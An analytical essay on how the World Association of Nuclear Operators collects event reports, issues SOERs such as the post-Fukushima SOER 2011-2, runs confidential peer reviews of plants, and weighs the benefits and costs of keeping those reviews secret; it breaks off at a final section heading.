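WANO event report PAR 22-1322 describes how wrongly closed return and bypass lines at Tihange, a nuclear plant in Belgium, damaged a shaft seal on one of the pumps that circulate the reactor's cooling water. Maanshan, a plant in southern Taiwan, used the report in a training course for its control-room crews. When inspectors from Taiwan's Nuclear Safety Commission checked the crews' training, they found two more foreign cases in the same course. In one, pressure and temperature drifted out of range at Golfech in France while the reactor was on hot standby, and in the other, Sizewell in Britain shut down unexpectedly after several simultaneous faults in the protection system.

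These events are small compared with Three Mile Island or Chernobyl. Even so, crews in Taiwan were studying a pump seal in Belgium, whereas the crew at Chernobyl had not known what damaged the fuel in another Soviet reactor of the same design.

### From the plant to the regional centre

Members must report any event that meets WANO's written criteria. Peter Prozesky, then WANO's chief executive, described the rule in an EPRI Journal interview, *Advancing Safety in a Growing, Interconnected Fleet* (19 September 2017). WANO's reference manual, MN 01, has one set of criteria for operating reactors and another for reactors being built, commissioned, refurbished or dismantled. Reports fall into four grades: significant, noteworthy, trending and other.

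The IAEA gives a statistical reason for collecting minor events. As plants become safer, serious incidents become too rare to support firm conclusions, while near misses and small faults are still common enough to show which safety barriers are weakening. The eleven relief valve failures before Three Mile Island were events of this kind.

Collecting small events also creates work, because someone at the plant has to decide which faults deserve a full investigation. IAEA guidance recommends fixed thresholds so that many small problems do not crowd out the important ones. The plant's own staff then look for the cause and write the report.

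So WANO receives the operator's account of what happened and why, and no outsider has yet tested the explanation. WANO would have received the false official explanation of the Leningrad accident unchallenged. The reports name the plant, at least to other members. The Maanshan crews knew that the seal had failed at Tihange, so their managers could ask Tihange about it.

The report goes to the operator's regional centre. The "PAR" in the Tihange number presumably stands for Paris, the centre to which the plant's owner belongs. WANO then screens and analyses what it has collected, according to its *Peer review*. How well this works depends on how the reports are written. In September 2024 the Tokyo centre held the first meeting of a network of people who handle event reports at member companies. The subjects included how to write a good summary and choose the right tags, according to *WANO-TC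 運轉經驗單一聯絡人網絡啟動會議* (陳, 2024), a Taiwanese engineer's trip report. Tags are codes that let someone search a database by component, say, or by cause. If the Tihange report had the wrong tags, another plant with the same kind of pump might never find it.

The people at that meeting came from Japan, South Korea, India, Pakistan, China and Taiwan. India and Pakistan have fought several wars, and Beijing claims Taiwan as its territory, but staff from their plants met to discuss how to describe a fault.

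### From single reports to recommendations

WANO's members sent 2,352 event reports in 2014, 39% more than the year before, according to WANO's *2014 Year-End Highlights Report* (2014). That is about 45 a week, more than the staff of one plant could study carefully. The reports go into a members-only online database, which held 16,420 of them by the end of 2014. A central team, which the IAEA says has members from all four regional centres, looks for events and trends that matter to other plants.

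Most reports probably go only into the database and the team's monthly summary. In 2014 the team issued three new Significant Event Reports, one for about every 780 event reports it received. It also revised four briefing sheets, which crews read just before starting a particular job.

WANO's *Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs)* explains how the main documents differ. A Significant Event Report analyses a serious event in depth and is advisory, so plants should review its lessons and act on those that apply. A Significant Operating Experience Report (SOER) covers serious events or a trend across many events, and WANO expects every member to carry out the report's recommendations.

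Grouping reports can reveal a problem that staff at a single plant would not notice. Many of the events that WANO had graded as significant in recent years involved injuries to workers, though each must have looked like a local matter to staff at the plant where it happened. These events led WANO to issue SOER 2024-1, on how managers can prevent deaths and serious injuries.

Prozesky told EPRI Journal that SOER recommendations are mandatory. WANO's requirement is weaker than a regulator's would be, and the pressure to comply comes from the next peer review and from other executives. Dixon writes in *New Significant Operating Experience Report Workshops in Paris* that corrective action is part of membership and that reviewers go through each recommendation. According to WANO's *Year-End Highlights Report 2021*, its chairman and chief executive also held regional meetings that year where the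 heads of member companies discussed how far they had carried out SOER recommendations.

WANO published its first Significant Operating Experience Report (SOER) in 1998, nine years after its founding. Until then it could circulate warnings but had no such document to make members act on them. The letter to the RBMK plants after the Ignalina measurements also gave a warning without a way to make the plants act on it.

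### How the governments' system differs

The incident reporting system that the IAEA and the Nuclear Energy Agency run between governments carries far fewer reports than WANO's. States sent 246 from 2015 to 2017, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency's review of those reports (NEA, 2020). That is an average of 82 a year, compared with WANO's 2,352 in 2014.

| | WANO | System between governments |
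|---|---|---|
| Sender | The operator | A national authority, usually the regulator |
| Threshold | WANO's written criteria, which take in minor events | The authority's judgement of what matters for safety |
| Readers | WANO members | Authorities in participating countries, and those they pass it to |
| Duty to act | Members must carry out SOER recommendations | None that comes with the report |

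Regulators need to know about problems that might call for new rules, so the smaller number is not a fault in itself. A working group at the Nuclear Energy Agency used to review the reports and oversee their quality, according to the agency's *Working Group on Operating Experience (WGOE)*.

Japan's regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), also reads them. NRA's *スクリーニング結果（案）* (2023), a draft list of screening decisions, covers 21 reports from the system. The staff set aside 13 because the problems came from operators' mistakes in running or maintaining their plants, and any lessons were for operators to take up. They marked none of the 21 for further study.

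That is a reasonable way for a regulator to read the reports, but those 13 are the ones a control-room crew or a maintenance manager would most want to see. Japanese operators may have heard about the events another way, such as through WANO.

The IAEA standard *Operating Experience Feedback for Nuclear Installations* repeats a requirement that operators "obtain and evaluate" experience from other plants, including those abroad, though like other IAEA standards it is not binding in itself. *Challenges and Strategies for the Standardization of WANO Best Practices* (Zhou, Luo and Lee, 2026) describes a national database in China that combines event reports from Chinese plants with experience from abroad. Operators, the regulator and its technical advisers share its contents. Chinese operators also exchange reports through WANO.

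### SOER 2011-2

An earthquake and tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan on 11 March 2011. WANO sent its members SOER 2011-2 on 17 March, while the accident was still going on. *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2011), a talk that WANO's managing director gave that August, describes what happened next.

The SOER told every member to check four things:

- whether the plant could cope with events worse than its designers had planned for
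- whether it could cope with a blackout, the loss of all its alternating-current power
- whether it could cope with flooding from inside or outside the plant
- whether an earthquake could disable the equipment it needed against fire and flood.

Answers were due at the London office by 13 May, eight weeks later. WANO could not wait for the usual investigation, report and analysis, because nobody yet knew exactly what had happened inside the reactors. It asked plants whether they could survive conditions like those at Fukushima, which they could answer without knowing the full cause.

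Every commercial reactor answered except those at Fukushima Daiichi and the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant. Felgate listed the most common gaps:

| Gap | Findings |
|---|---|
| Equipment that a plant would need in an earthquake has no earthquake rating | 218 |
| Procedures need writing, revising or putting into use | 203 |
| Equipment for severe accidents is in the wrong place or in poor storage | 151 |
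| Preventive maintenance needs adding or revising | 88 |
| The plant needs modifications before it can use all its severe-accident strategies | 80 |
| Equipment that should be ready for use is unavailable or does not work | 79 |
| Training needs creating, revising or carrying out | 72 |

These come to 891 findings. Felgate's slides do not show how they were spread across the world's roughly 440 reactors, so we can't tell whether half the plants had a problem with earthquakes or a few plants had many. The findings also vary in seriousness. A pump without an earthquake rating may have met every condition of the plant's licence. The 79 findings of unavailable or broken equipment are more worrying, because that equipment should have been ready for use.

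A year later, Felgate (2012) described the full cycle for the Fukushima SOERs in *Post-Fukushima WANO*. Members acted urgently and reported what they had done and what gaps they had found. WANO analysed these reports and sent its findings back so that each plant could compare itself with the others. It then followed up on the gaps, and peer reviewers were to inspect the results. By then WANO had issued two more SOERs on the accident, one on cooling for spent fuel and one on long blackouts.

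Felgate said the net result was significant safety improvements across the industry. That is plausible, but he ran the organisation, the operators had assessed their own plants, and the slides give the number of gaps found but not the number closed.

Everyone already knew about Fukushima, so the SOER's speed is less typical of the system than its follow-up. In 2012 WANO set up a quick notice to the heads of member companies for events that make the news. It had sent 15 by 2015, according to WANO (2015). WANO still can't share news of a near miss known only inside a plant until the plant reports it.

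### Not reporting, not reading and not acting

In August 2011 Felgate counted about 30 reactors, roughly 7% of the world's total, that were not sending event reports. WANO's goal was only one report per reactor per year.

Some of those reactors may have had a quiet year. The 2014 figures imply that members sent about 1,690 reports in 2013, a little under four per reactor. If events occurred at random at that rate across 440 reactors, about nine (440 × e^(−3.85)) would have nothing to report in a given year, and fewer than one would have nothing to report two years running. Chance could explain more of Felgate's 30, because plants differ and the rate was probably lower in 2011, given that he said reporting had been rising steadily. This rough estimate suggests that a second silent year is much stronger evidence of a problem than a first, since an operator's reasons for staying silent, such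 as fear of a leak, would not go away after a year. Felgate's figure does not distinguish reactors that were silent for one year from those silent for two.

Prozesky said in September 2017 that WANO still occasionally saw silent units and worked with them on their reporting, but he gave no number. In 2021 WANO sent chief nuclear officers, the executives in charge of their companies' reactors, updates on how many events the industry was reporting. Those updates are on the members' website, but WANO's public report for 2021 gives no total for event reports or silent units. Felgate's count from 2011 appears to be the only public one, so nobody outside WANO can tell whether the problem has shrunk.

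WANO can now also spot a plant in trouble from performance data, which it receives each quarter. NucNet reports that by the end of 2025 WANO was using its monitoring scheme at more than 400 reactors. The indicators cover seven areas, including maintenance and equipment reliability, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*. A plant that sends no event reports may still show a decline in these figures, but other plants can't learn from them which part failed or why.

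An event that staff hide from their own company is harder to detect than a company's failure to send reports. On 8 February 2012, during a refuelling shutdown, a human error cut off outside power to Kori 1 in South Korea. One emergency diesel generator was out of service for maintenance and the other failed to start. The reactor had no alternating current for 12 minutes and no cooling for 19, and the temperature of its cooling water rose from 37°C to 58.3°C. The station manager hid this from the regulator and from his own company's headquarters, as Felgate told his audience that August, so headquarters could not have reported it to WANO.

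Kori 1 must also have been among the reactors that answered SOER 2011-2, since every commercial reactor outside Fukushima did. Less than a year later, it suffered the kind of blackout that plants were supposed to prepare for under the SOER. The plant may still have done the original check honestly, since a generator that works in May can fail the next February, but answering the SOER did not guarantee that the equipment would start.

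WANO can count the reports it receives more easily than it can tell who has read and understood them. According to the textbook *Nuclear Safety*, the reader's task is to ask, "Could it happen in the plant I am considering now?" Somebody has to answer that for each relevant report, often while reading in a second language about a different plant design. WANO offers SOERs and Significant Event Reports in several languages, with training material, which makes it easier to reach the staff who need them.

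Felgate's most damaging figure in 2011 was that 62% of the most important events of 2010 were directly related to experience already on file. By that count, most of these events had a precedent that could have served as a warning. But his slides do not give the number of events or define "directly related", and with thousands of reports on file it is easy to find a precedent after the fact. The figure also does not distinguish between plants that had missed the earlier reports and plants that had read them and done nothing. Even if the true share were half as large, the industry would still have been repeating many of its mistakes. A year later Felgate said that the industry had not embraced the full value of operating experience.

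A plant that missed a report needs better summaries and tags, and perhaps more staff to read them. A plant that read the report but did nothing needs someone to come and check. Zhou and colleagues note that researchers widely agree that the exchange works only if operators turn lessons into routine practice. A review of reports from the governments' system, summarised on the disaster-risk website PreventionWeb, likewise concludes that writing reports is worthwhile only if it lowers risk.

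In 2011 WANO wanted to review every plant at least once every six years, but 21 stations were overdue, and some had gone 10 to 13 years between reviews. The interval is now four years, with a follow-up visit after two. Since 2014 reviewers have also been able to use a database that tracks how far members have carried out SOER recommendations.

Some problems have persisted despite these changes. SOER 2013-1 dealt with weaknesses in the basic skills of control-room crews, and in 2021 WANO set up a task force on the same subject. In August 2024 the Tokyo centre held a workshop on it because events and peer reviews still showed the same weaknesses and members had not kept up the actions the SOER recommended. A plant can carry out a recommendation before a peer review and let it lapse afterwards.

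## Peer reviews of one operator's plant by others

An event report contains only what a plant's own staff noticed and were willing to write down. In a peer review, people from other plants visit the plant, spend at least ten working days watching its staff, and then tell the company's chief executive what they think is wrong.

WANO took its peer review method from INPO. Anatoly Kontsevoy, the director of WANO's Moscow centre, watched the INPO evaluation at Fort Calhoun in September 1991 to see about starting a similar system in the Soviet Union, according to Lukowski. The Soviet Union dissolved three months later, and its plants joined WANO's own review programme instead.

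### What the reviewers do

Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Zaporizhzhia, joined his first review team in 2013 and described the process for Nuclear Engineering International, where he is also the cartoonist. Ten years earlier Wahlström, Wilpert and Rollenhagen (2003), in *Reflections on the WANO Peer Review Process*, had described it from WANO's documents and conversations with its staff. Together the two accounts give this timetable:

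| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| About six months before | The plant sends the reviewers its procedures, performance figures, event analyses and self-assessment |
| Before the visit | The team leader and a few reviewers make a preliminary trip |
| First week | The team trains together and gets to know the plant |
| Second week | Reviewers watch work, interview staff and compare notes every day |
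| Third week | The team sorts its observations into findings and drafts the report |
| Three to five weeks later | The team leader presents the final report to the chief executive and the station manager |
| One to two years later | A smaller team returns to check progress |

The plant invites the review team, and its government and regulator play no part. The team has up to 25 reviewers and a leader, who must have reached the level of plant manager and have at least ten years in the industry. Reviewers need five years in the industry and experience as, for example, a shift manager or head of department. They come from several countries and, whenever possible, from all four WANO regions. In 2003 WANO covered only their direct costs, so their employers were in effect donating several weeks of an experienced manager's time.

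The reviewers judge the plant against WANO's Performance Objectives and Criteria. This document covers the main departments, such as operations, maintenance, chemistry and radiation protection, and subjects that run across them, such as fire protection and how well the plant learns from events elsewhere. Kovynev says it "looks like a description of an ideal nuclear station." A plant can therefore satisfy every condition of its licence and still get a long list of criticisms. WANO calls each criticism an "area for improvement", meaning a gap between the plant and excellence.

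Industry bodies rarely set standards that high. Oil companies told the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill that the safety standards of their trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator", which almost every company could already meet. The commission thought the institute's role as the industry's main lobbyist had compromised its standards. WANO does not lobby, so it has less reason to write criteria that suit its weakest members.

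Suppose a reviewer sees a technician skip a step in a written procedure. The reviewer records this as a fact, without giving an opinion or blaming the technician. At the daily team meeting the others ask, "So what?", and the reviewer has to explain how skipping the step could affect safety. If colleagues have seen people skip steps in other departments, the team groups these facts and looks for a common cause. The team might then write an area for improvement about how the plant's managers enforce procedures, with examples, an estimate of how widespread the problem is, and its possible consequences.

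The host hears the findings as they develop. Each reviewer has a counterpart at the plant who answers questions, and the team meets the host's representatives every day to check that it has recorded its observations correctly. At a final briefing, the team makes sure the senior managers accept the facts behind each finding. By the time the chief executive sees the report, his managers have had two weeks to correct any mistakes, so they can't easily tell him the reviewers misunderstood.

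The team also tries to explain why the plant's managers have not solved each problem themselves. They may have missed the decline, investigated it badly, or chosen a remedy that did not work. If an outside team had asked such questions at Chernobyl after the 1984 letter about the control rods, it might well have found that the operating procedures had never included the proposed limit.

The report lists strengths and areas for improvement, and it goes only to the operator and the regional centres. Staff at the regional centre, working separately from the review team, check the quality of the findings and look for problems that several plants share. They can then send help, such as a technical support mission, in which a few specialists from other plants spend about a week on one problem.

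Peer reviews go much further than the exchange visits of the early 1990s, when the host could decide what to show. Reviewers choose how to divide their time between interviews, documents and watching work. They also watch control-room crews handle problems in a simulator, where poor habits are hard to hide. But the plant knows months ahead that they are coming. Wahlström and colleagues mention plants that assess themselves beforehand partly to reduce the number of observations the reviewers will make. This does no harm if the plant fixes the faults it finds, but if it only tidies up for a fortnight, the reviewers will see it in better condition than usual.

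Reviewers think of themselves as partners, not inspectors, Kovynev says, but he admits that nobody who likes their job enjoys having someone review it.

### From Paks to every plant in the world

WANO began its reviews as a voluntary pilot programme in 1991. The first took place in 1992 at Paks in Hungary, according to WANO. Paks was a good test of whether the method could work outside America, because its reactors were Soviet-designed and Hungary had been a Soviet ally until 1989.

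Nuclear Engineering International reported that WANO expected to have reviewed nearly 40% of its members' sites by the end of 1998 and aimed to reach half by 2000. It met that goal. Wahlström and colleagues wrote in 2003 that WANO expected to have reviewed every operating plant by 2005. That took until 2010, even though WANO made reviews an obligation of membership in 2006. Felgate told Dalton (2010), in *WANO Peer Review Milestone ‘A Significant Accomplishment’*, that every nuclear unit in the world had "voluntarily signed up". That was true of Paks, but it fits less well for the last plants reviewed, which had been under an obligation for up to four years. Reviewing the first half of the world's plants took about eight years and the second half about ten, though by then WANO was also reviewing some plants again. A purely voluntary programme would probably have missed some of the plants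 that most needed review.

The reviews changed again after the Fukushima accident. In October 2011 WANO's members voted unanimously for reforms that included shortening the interval between reviews from six years to four.

The reforms also introduced reviews of company headquarters, which look at how a company's leaders govern and oversee its plants. If headquarters controls the budget or hiring, a plant manager may be unable to fix a problem that reviewers find. Each company must have a corporate review every six years. WANO wanted every member to have had one by 2018, and reported in Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) that they all had.

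New reactors get a review before they start up. WANO did the first of these in 2003 at Khmelnytskyi and Rivne in Ukraine. The review team puts the new crews through simulated accidents. Prozesky told EPRI Journal that WANO requires the operator to correct any shortcomings before it loads the first fuel or starts the reactor. WANO has no legal power to stop a start-up, but this is the strictest condition it attaches to any of its reviews. The timing helps because the owner has to deal with WANO's findings before it can sell any electricity, whereas an operator with a running plant can promise to fix a problem later.

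Most of the new reactors were in Asia, so in 2012 WANO opened a branch in Hong Kong with specialists in these reviews. WANO (2019) announced that the branch would close that November and its staff would return to the regional centres and member companies.

After each review of an operating plant, WANO now also scores the plant's overall safety against the rest of the world's plants. Only the company's chief executive receives the score. Prozesky said the aim was to make members more accountable, and that he would like chief executives to discuss their scores with each other.

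### What INPO can do to a weak plant

That discussion is optional in WANO, but INPO has made it unavoidable by showing every American plant's grade to all the chief executives at their annual meeting. Older accounts describe five grades, while more recent ones describe four, from 1 for the best plants to 4 for those with serious operational problems.

A poor evaluation can also cost an American company money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) reports that the industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), insures only members of INPO and uses INPO's inspections to decide whom to insure and at what price. An operator that left INPO would therefore lose its NEIL policy. NEIL's policyholders also own it, so when one utility has an accident, the others help pay for it. This gives them a financial reason to want strict inspections.

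Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, so he has an interest in showing that insurance makes industries safer. He concedes that the Three Mile Island accident happened even though the plant's operator already had liability insurance from another insurer. The pressure also depends on how much a bad grade adds to the premium. A small surcharge would matter less to a utility than a week without electricity sales, and less to its chief executive than a bad grade in front of his peers. The rule that NEIL insures only INPO members may well do more to keep companies in line than the premiums do.

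No single insurer covers WANO's members around the world, so a poor review does not automatically raise anyone's premium or threaten a policy. WANO also can't easily call in a regulator, because it promises its members that it will not give their reviews to outsiders, and it deals with a different regulator in every country. Trout, citing Rees's history of INPO, says that INPO once brought down a plant owner's top executives by leaking damaging information to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, apparently in the Peach Bottom case.

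The US Navy's experience suggests that reviewers can keep up this kind of pressure and still work as partners. After losing a nuclear submarine in 1963, the Navy set up a safety programme called SUBSAFE. The commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill reports that the Navy treats SUBSAFE audits as constructive learning more than as exams by outsiders. A separate safety authority still enforces compliance, and each submarine has to keep its certificate for as long as it serves. The Navy has lost no certified submarine since. But the Navy can give orders to everyone involved, while WANO's members joined by choice and could leave.

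IAEA reviews are less frank than WANO's. The agency has sent teams to plants since 1982, using a procedure very similar to WANO's. Governments arrange these missions and the results often become public, which Wahlström and colleagues say tends to make the reports "quite diplomatic". WANO's reviewers can be blunter because fewer people will read their reports, but WANO must rely on those few readers to act.

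### Late reviews

The 21 stations that Felgate counted as overdue in 2011 had all been through at least one review, so their owners had accepted the principle of peer review. WANO also needed enough reviewers, and Felgate's slides don't show whether reluctant hosts or a shortage of teams caused the delays.

WANO responded by shortening the interval, which seems odd when members were already missing the target. Kearney (2011), in *WANO expands scope of activities*, reported that members that did not comply would face sanctions. In 2018, WANO described the new cycle as obliging members to host the reviews but didn't mention a penalty. A threat to expel a member for putting off a review would be no more credible than a threat to expel a silent one. It may have mattered more that every chief executive had now voted for the four-year interval, so one who put off a review would have to explain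 the delay to the others.

The shorter interval also needs many more reviewers. For every 100 stations, a six-year cycle requires about 17 reviews a year and a four-year cycle requires 25. With 25 reviewers on each team, the four-year cycle has 625 places to fill each year instead of about 420, not counting follow-up visits. WANO has tried to reduce the load by accepting reviews by other bodies, such as INPO, the IAEA and Japan's industry safety body, if they are as rigorous as its own.

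This makes sense, because a plant gains little from two long inspections close together. By 1998, WANO and the IAEA had already agreed to keep their visits to the same plant at least two years apart. But the reviews have to be equally thorough and frank, and an IAEA report that might become public may be less frank.

### Findings that come back

Reviewers often return to a plant and find the same problems. Wahlström and colleagues noticed this in 2003, and Felgate still listed repeat areas for improvement as a concern in 2011. The researchers suggested that a finding may be too abstract for people to connect with their daily work, or that staff may be too busy with urgent tasks to deal with subtler problems. They also suggested that a finding may reflect a dilemma in the organisation that has no good solution, like that of the Khmelnytskyi manager whose reactor heated the town.

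WANO's staff told the researchers they weren't sure how best to deal with the problem. Since then WANO has done the most about the first two causes. Review teams explain why managers haven't solved a problem, which makes the finding less abstract. A visit at the two-year point and a score that drops if nothing improves make it harder to put off acting on the finding. WANO (2017) also planned for reviewers at operating plants to regularly watch control-room crews handle abnormal conditions. Criticism is unlikely to seem abstract to a crew that has just mishandled a simulated accident in front of foreign colleagues.

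None of this helps much when a plant faces a real dilemma, which may take money or a decision from headquarters to resolve. The corporate reviews could help if the reviewers connect what they see at headquarters with what other teams keep finding at the plant.

### Different standards in different regions

The four regional centres have run the reviews differently. Felgate said in 2011 that "most" of them carried out follow-up visits. Prozesky recalled that after Fukushima some people in the industry complained that WANO's programmes were inconsistent across regions. An earlier complaint, in the 1990s, was that WANO was too American. Pate, who had run INPO, thought this perhaps reflected WANO's early reliance on INPO.

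Reviewers can't settle these differences with the criteria alone. The criteria describe an ideal plant, but reviewers start from what they happen to see and decide as a group whether it matters. Wahlström and colleagues heard of team members who objected strongly to a practice because people did things differently at home. The critic may have been right, or the host may have had a good reason for the practice. The researchers thought establishing clearer norms was perhaps the largest methodological problem in the process.

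WANO has responded by mixing nationalities on its teams and training them to recognise cultural bias. Regional centres sometimes review a plant together, as two did at Rivne in 2017. WANO also made its London office responsible for checking that the regions keep to the same standards. World Nuclear News' *Moves to strengthen WANO* reported that the London office and each region would also assess themselves, to improve the "quality and consistency" of their work. WANO says it does these self-assessments every four years and follows them up after two, the same schedule it uses for plants.

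Consistency matters more now that WANO gives each plant a score. If one region's teams are more lenient than another's, a chief executive might see a good score and conclude that his plant is safer than it is.

### Reviewers who will be reviewed

Reviewers have some reason to soften their criticism, because each works for a company whose own plants WANO will review. If a team's 25 members came from 25 of 100 stations, and WANO picked later teams at random from the same 100, each of the 25 stations would have about a one in four chance that its own next review team included someone from the plant it had criticised.

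Reviewers also have a reason to be strict, because an accident at the plant they are reviewing could hurt their own company. But that danger is remote compared with the immediate awkwardness of offending colleagues. Mixed teams are probably better protection, since people from many companies and countries would have to quietly agree to go easy on the host. The regional centre also makes an independent check of the findings, but it is less independent than it sounds because member companies lend staff to the centres. In 2003 most WANO staff served for five years or less, after which they would presumably go back to plants that WANO reviews.

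A more serious weakness is that people from one industry tend to overlook the same things. In February 2010 WANO announced that it had reviewed every commercial plant in the world, which must have included Fukushima Daiichi. The tsunami struck thirteen months later. Felgate said afterwards that WANO, and to some extent the industry, had concentrated more on preventing accidents than on limiting the damage from them. Reviewers who shared that emphasis were unlikely to press a plant's staff hard on what they would do if prevention failed.

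In 2003 Wahlström and colleagues suggested occasionally inviting safety managers from airlines, chemical plants or hospitals to join review teams. WANO's policy at the time was to use only people from nuclear plants, which made it easier for the hosts to trust them. After Fukushima, WANO made emergency preparedness a core subject of its reviews and added severe accidents and spent fuel storage. Those changes address the weaknesses the accident exposed, but a team drawn entirely from nuclear plants could still miss the next problem.

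## What confidentiality gains and what it costs

All of WANO's programmes run under a "strict code of confidentiality", as World Nuclear News put it in 2009. WANO does not let outsiders read its review teams' reports, so if a team of nuclear insiders overlooks a problem, nobody outside the industry is likely to point it out.

WANO does not seem to have published the code, so the best way to infer its rules is to look at who receives its documents. The World Institute for Nuclear Security (WINS), a separate body that helps operators share ways to protect plants against attack, has published its own *Members' Code of Conduct and Confidentiality*. A member that breaks it risks exclusion.

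### Who may read what

| Material | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Event reports, Significant Event Reports and SOERs | All members |
| SOER recommendations | All members and, under an agreement of September 2012, the IAEA |
| The report of a peer review | The operator and WANO's regional centres |
| General lessons from many peer reviews | All members |
| A plant's overall score | The company's chief executive |
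| Documents marked "open distribution" | Anyone |

Control-room crews at a member company may study event reports, as those at Maanshan did. Fewer people see a peer review. The WANO guideline *Independent Oversight* (Selting, 2018) suggests that a company's safety committee, which can include outside experts, might examine problems WANO's reviewers found.

WANO does not send its review of a plant to the plant's regulator, and it shares a little more with the IAEA. The talk *Importance of world's sharing the lessons of the accident and utilising them* (2013), by WANO's chairman Jacques Regaldo, lists the terms of the 2012 agreement between the two bodies. The IAEA can see the recommendations in WANO's Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs), WANO can search the IAEA's database of events, and the two exchange reviewers and meet twice a year. After Fukushima, the IAEA's head, Yukiya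 Amano, had also asked that they keep exchanging information about the results of their reviews, "subject to any confidentiality considerations", which left WANO free to withhold some of it. WANO's public documents don't mention giving anything to insurers.

The public gets general advice and worldwide averages. When WANO created the "open distribution" category in 2014, it said this "in no way alters" its duty to protect members' sensitive information. The guideline on oversight is open, and so is WANO's *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), but the 2025 guideline refers readers to a members-only WANO website.

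WANO can keep its own promise of confidentiality, but it can't change the law in its members' countries. Many members are state bodies, and some may be subject to freedom-of-information laws like the one through which Rees obtained INPO's documents.

WANO keeps its reports confidential, but its members know which plant each report is about. They can therefore question the plant's staff and press them if the same problem recurs. Both would be much harder if the reports were anonymous, with their source hidden even from other members.

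Confidentiality is also different from immunity, which would protect the source from punishment. If a regulator learns of an event in some other way, the operator can't avoid a penalty by saying it told WANO. WANO doesn't protect an employee from his own employer either, so a promise of secrecy between companies would not have helped the manager who hid the blackout at Kori 1.

### The argument for closed circulation

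The case for confidentiality has four premises:

1. Operators fear what regulators, journalists and courts would do with an honest account of their faults.
2. This fear makes them less candid.
3. If only other operators can read the account, the fear goes away.
4. Candid accounts help other plants avoid the same fault.

Ingemar Engkvist, then WANO's chief executive, explained WANO's confidentiality rule in World Nuclear News' *In Quotes* by saying that plants should be able to discuss their weaknesses without publicity at home or interference from regulators. An operator facing claims for damages would also not want its opponents to have a list of weaknesses it already knew about, though Engkvist did not mention courts. He did say that people do not always understand what WANO measures plants against. A plant that has broken no rule could look negligent to a journalist reading its areas for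 improvement. Fear of disclosure is therefore reasonable, and the concealment at Kori 1 is some evidence that managers act on it.

WANO relies mostly on its officers' judgement for the claim that people are more candid when what they say stays confidential. "People say things differently when they know what they say is public," Regaldo told Nuclear Engineering International in 2013. The best outside support comes from Wahlström and colleagues, who found the IAEA's often public reports more diplomatic than WANO's. But governments arrange the IAEA's reviews, which may also explain the polite wording.

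The same researchers also mention counterexamples. In the 1990s reviewers examined all of Ontario Hydro's nuclear plants in Canada, and the utility published the full review on its website. The review led the company to shut down several plants for extended periods. Two reviews of Swedish utilities, after an incident at the Barsebäck plant in 1992, also became public. These were special reviews done at times of trouble, and staff might be more guarded if they knew that the public would read about them every four years. Still, Ontario Hydro shows that a published review can be severe.

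The third premise is the weakest. In 2011, after 22 years of confidentiality, some units still reported nothing to WANO. Reporting rose sharply in 2014 although WANO had not made the reports any more secret, so something else must have caused the rise, perhaps the pressure on members after Fukushima. A chief executive may also fear his peers' contempt. Restricting reports to members does not remove that fear, and WANO relies on it.

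The fourth premise requires operators to use each other's reports as well as write them candidly. There is good evidence that they do use them, but not always. Nuclear Engineering International's *Good is not good enough* describes serious trouble at two plants, Davis-Besse in Ohio and Paks in Hungary, and criticises managers who "failed to consider readily available industry data".

WANO could test the second premise, that secrecy produces candour. Some events must appear both in its own database and in the IAEA's, which WANO has been able to search since the 2012 agreement. If the operators' confidential accounts are consistently franker about causes than the accounts sent through governments, that would be strong evidence for the confidentiality rule. WANO does not appear to have published such a comparison, so the premise is plausible but rests mainly on the word of people who run the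 system.

### What outsiders cannot find out

Fukushima shows the harm this secrecy can do. Vladimir Asmolov, WANO's president and a senior figure at the Russian state operator, said that IAEA and WANO missions had identified weaknesses in Japan before the accident and that the Japanese had not acted on them. His remarks come from a press report reposted on a blog (nf2045, 2012), so the account may be unreliable. He cited the regulator's position inside the industry ministry, its lack of technical competence, and the failure of Tepco, which ran Fukushima Daiichi, to make important safety improvements. The first two criticisms probably came from the IAEA, since WANO reviews operators, not regulators. The third could have come from WANO.

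If WANO's reviewers had warned Tepco about the relevant weaknesses, the review worked and WANO needed a way to make operators act on its warnings. If they had not, WANO needed better reviewers or better criteria. Kearney reports that WANO said the accident "was not a failure of WANO" but had revealed "gaps" in its activities. Outsiders can't check that statement, or Asmolov's, without the peer review reports.

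The public also has to take smaller claims on trust. Regaldo said in 2013 that there were no silent units left, but four years later Prozesky was still seeing some. Both may have been right at the time. Regaldo also declined to share the results of WANO's review of its own offices. The usual argument for secrecy is weaker here, because a finding about the London office would not expose a nuclear plant to its regulator.

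Six months after the Fukushima accident, Matthew Bunn and Olli Heinonen of Harvard's Belfer Center wrote in "Preventing the Next Fukushima" (*Science*, 2011) that WANO's reviews were confidential and run by the industry, while most reactors had never had one of the IAEA's more transparent safety reviews. They criticized WANO's secrecy only in that one sentence. Their larger complaint was that international bodies had weak authority and mostly voluntary standards.

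They wanted every country with major nuclear facilities to invite international reviews of safety and security, judged against stricter standards. The IAEA might visit only a fraction of plants at first, but operators elsewhere would have a reason to improve because their plants might be next. They did not ask WANO to open its files, so its reviews would stay confidential while the international ones added a public check. The drawback, as WANO's defenders say, is that staff may disclose less in a public review.

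Bunn and Heinonen also hoped that open reviews would rebuild public confidence, as they say an IAEA review did after an earthquake at Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant in 2007. But within four years the plant's owner, Tepco, had lost three reactors at Fukushima. Public confidence in a plant is worth having only if the reviewers checked for the right things.

Taebi and Mayer (2017), in *By Accident or by Design?*, expect transparency to improve safety more directly, through public pressure. This seems right for a country where voters and newspapers can put pressure on a utility. Transparency would do less where the state owns the plants and controls the press. Wahlström and colleagues also warned that using peer reviews to reassure the public could blur their purpose and cause unsound competition between plants or between reviewing bodies. If operators used good reviews as advertising, they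 would have a reason to prefer lenient reviewers.

Confidentiality protects poor performers most, since a plant with a good score would lose little if the score became public. People who live near a weak plant can't use its score to demand repairs or to decide whether to keep iodine tablets at home. Secrecy may still make them safer if it helps uncover faults that the operator then fixes. If the operator fixes nothing, residents lose the information without becoming any safer.

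### Stricker's proposal

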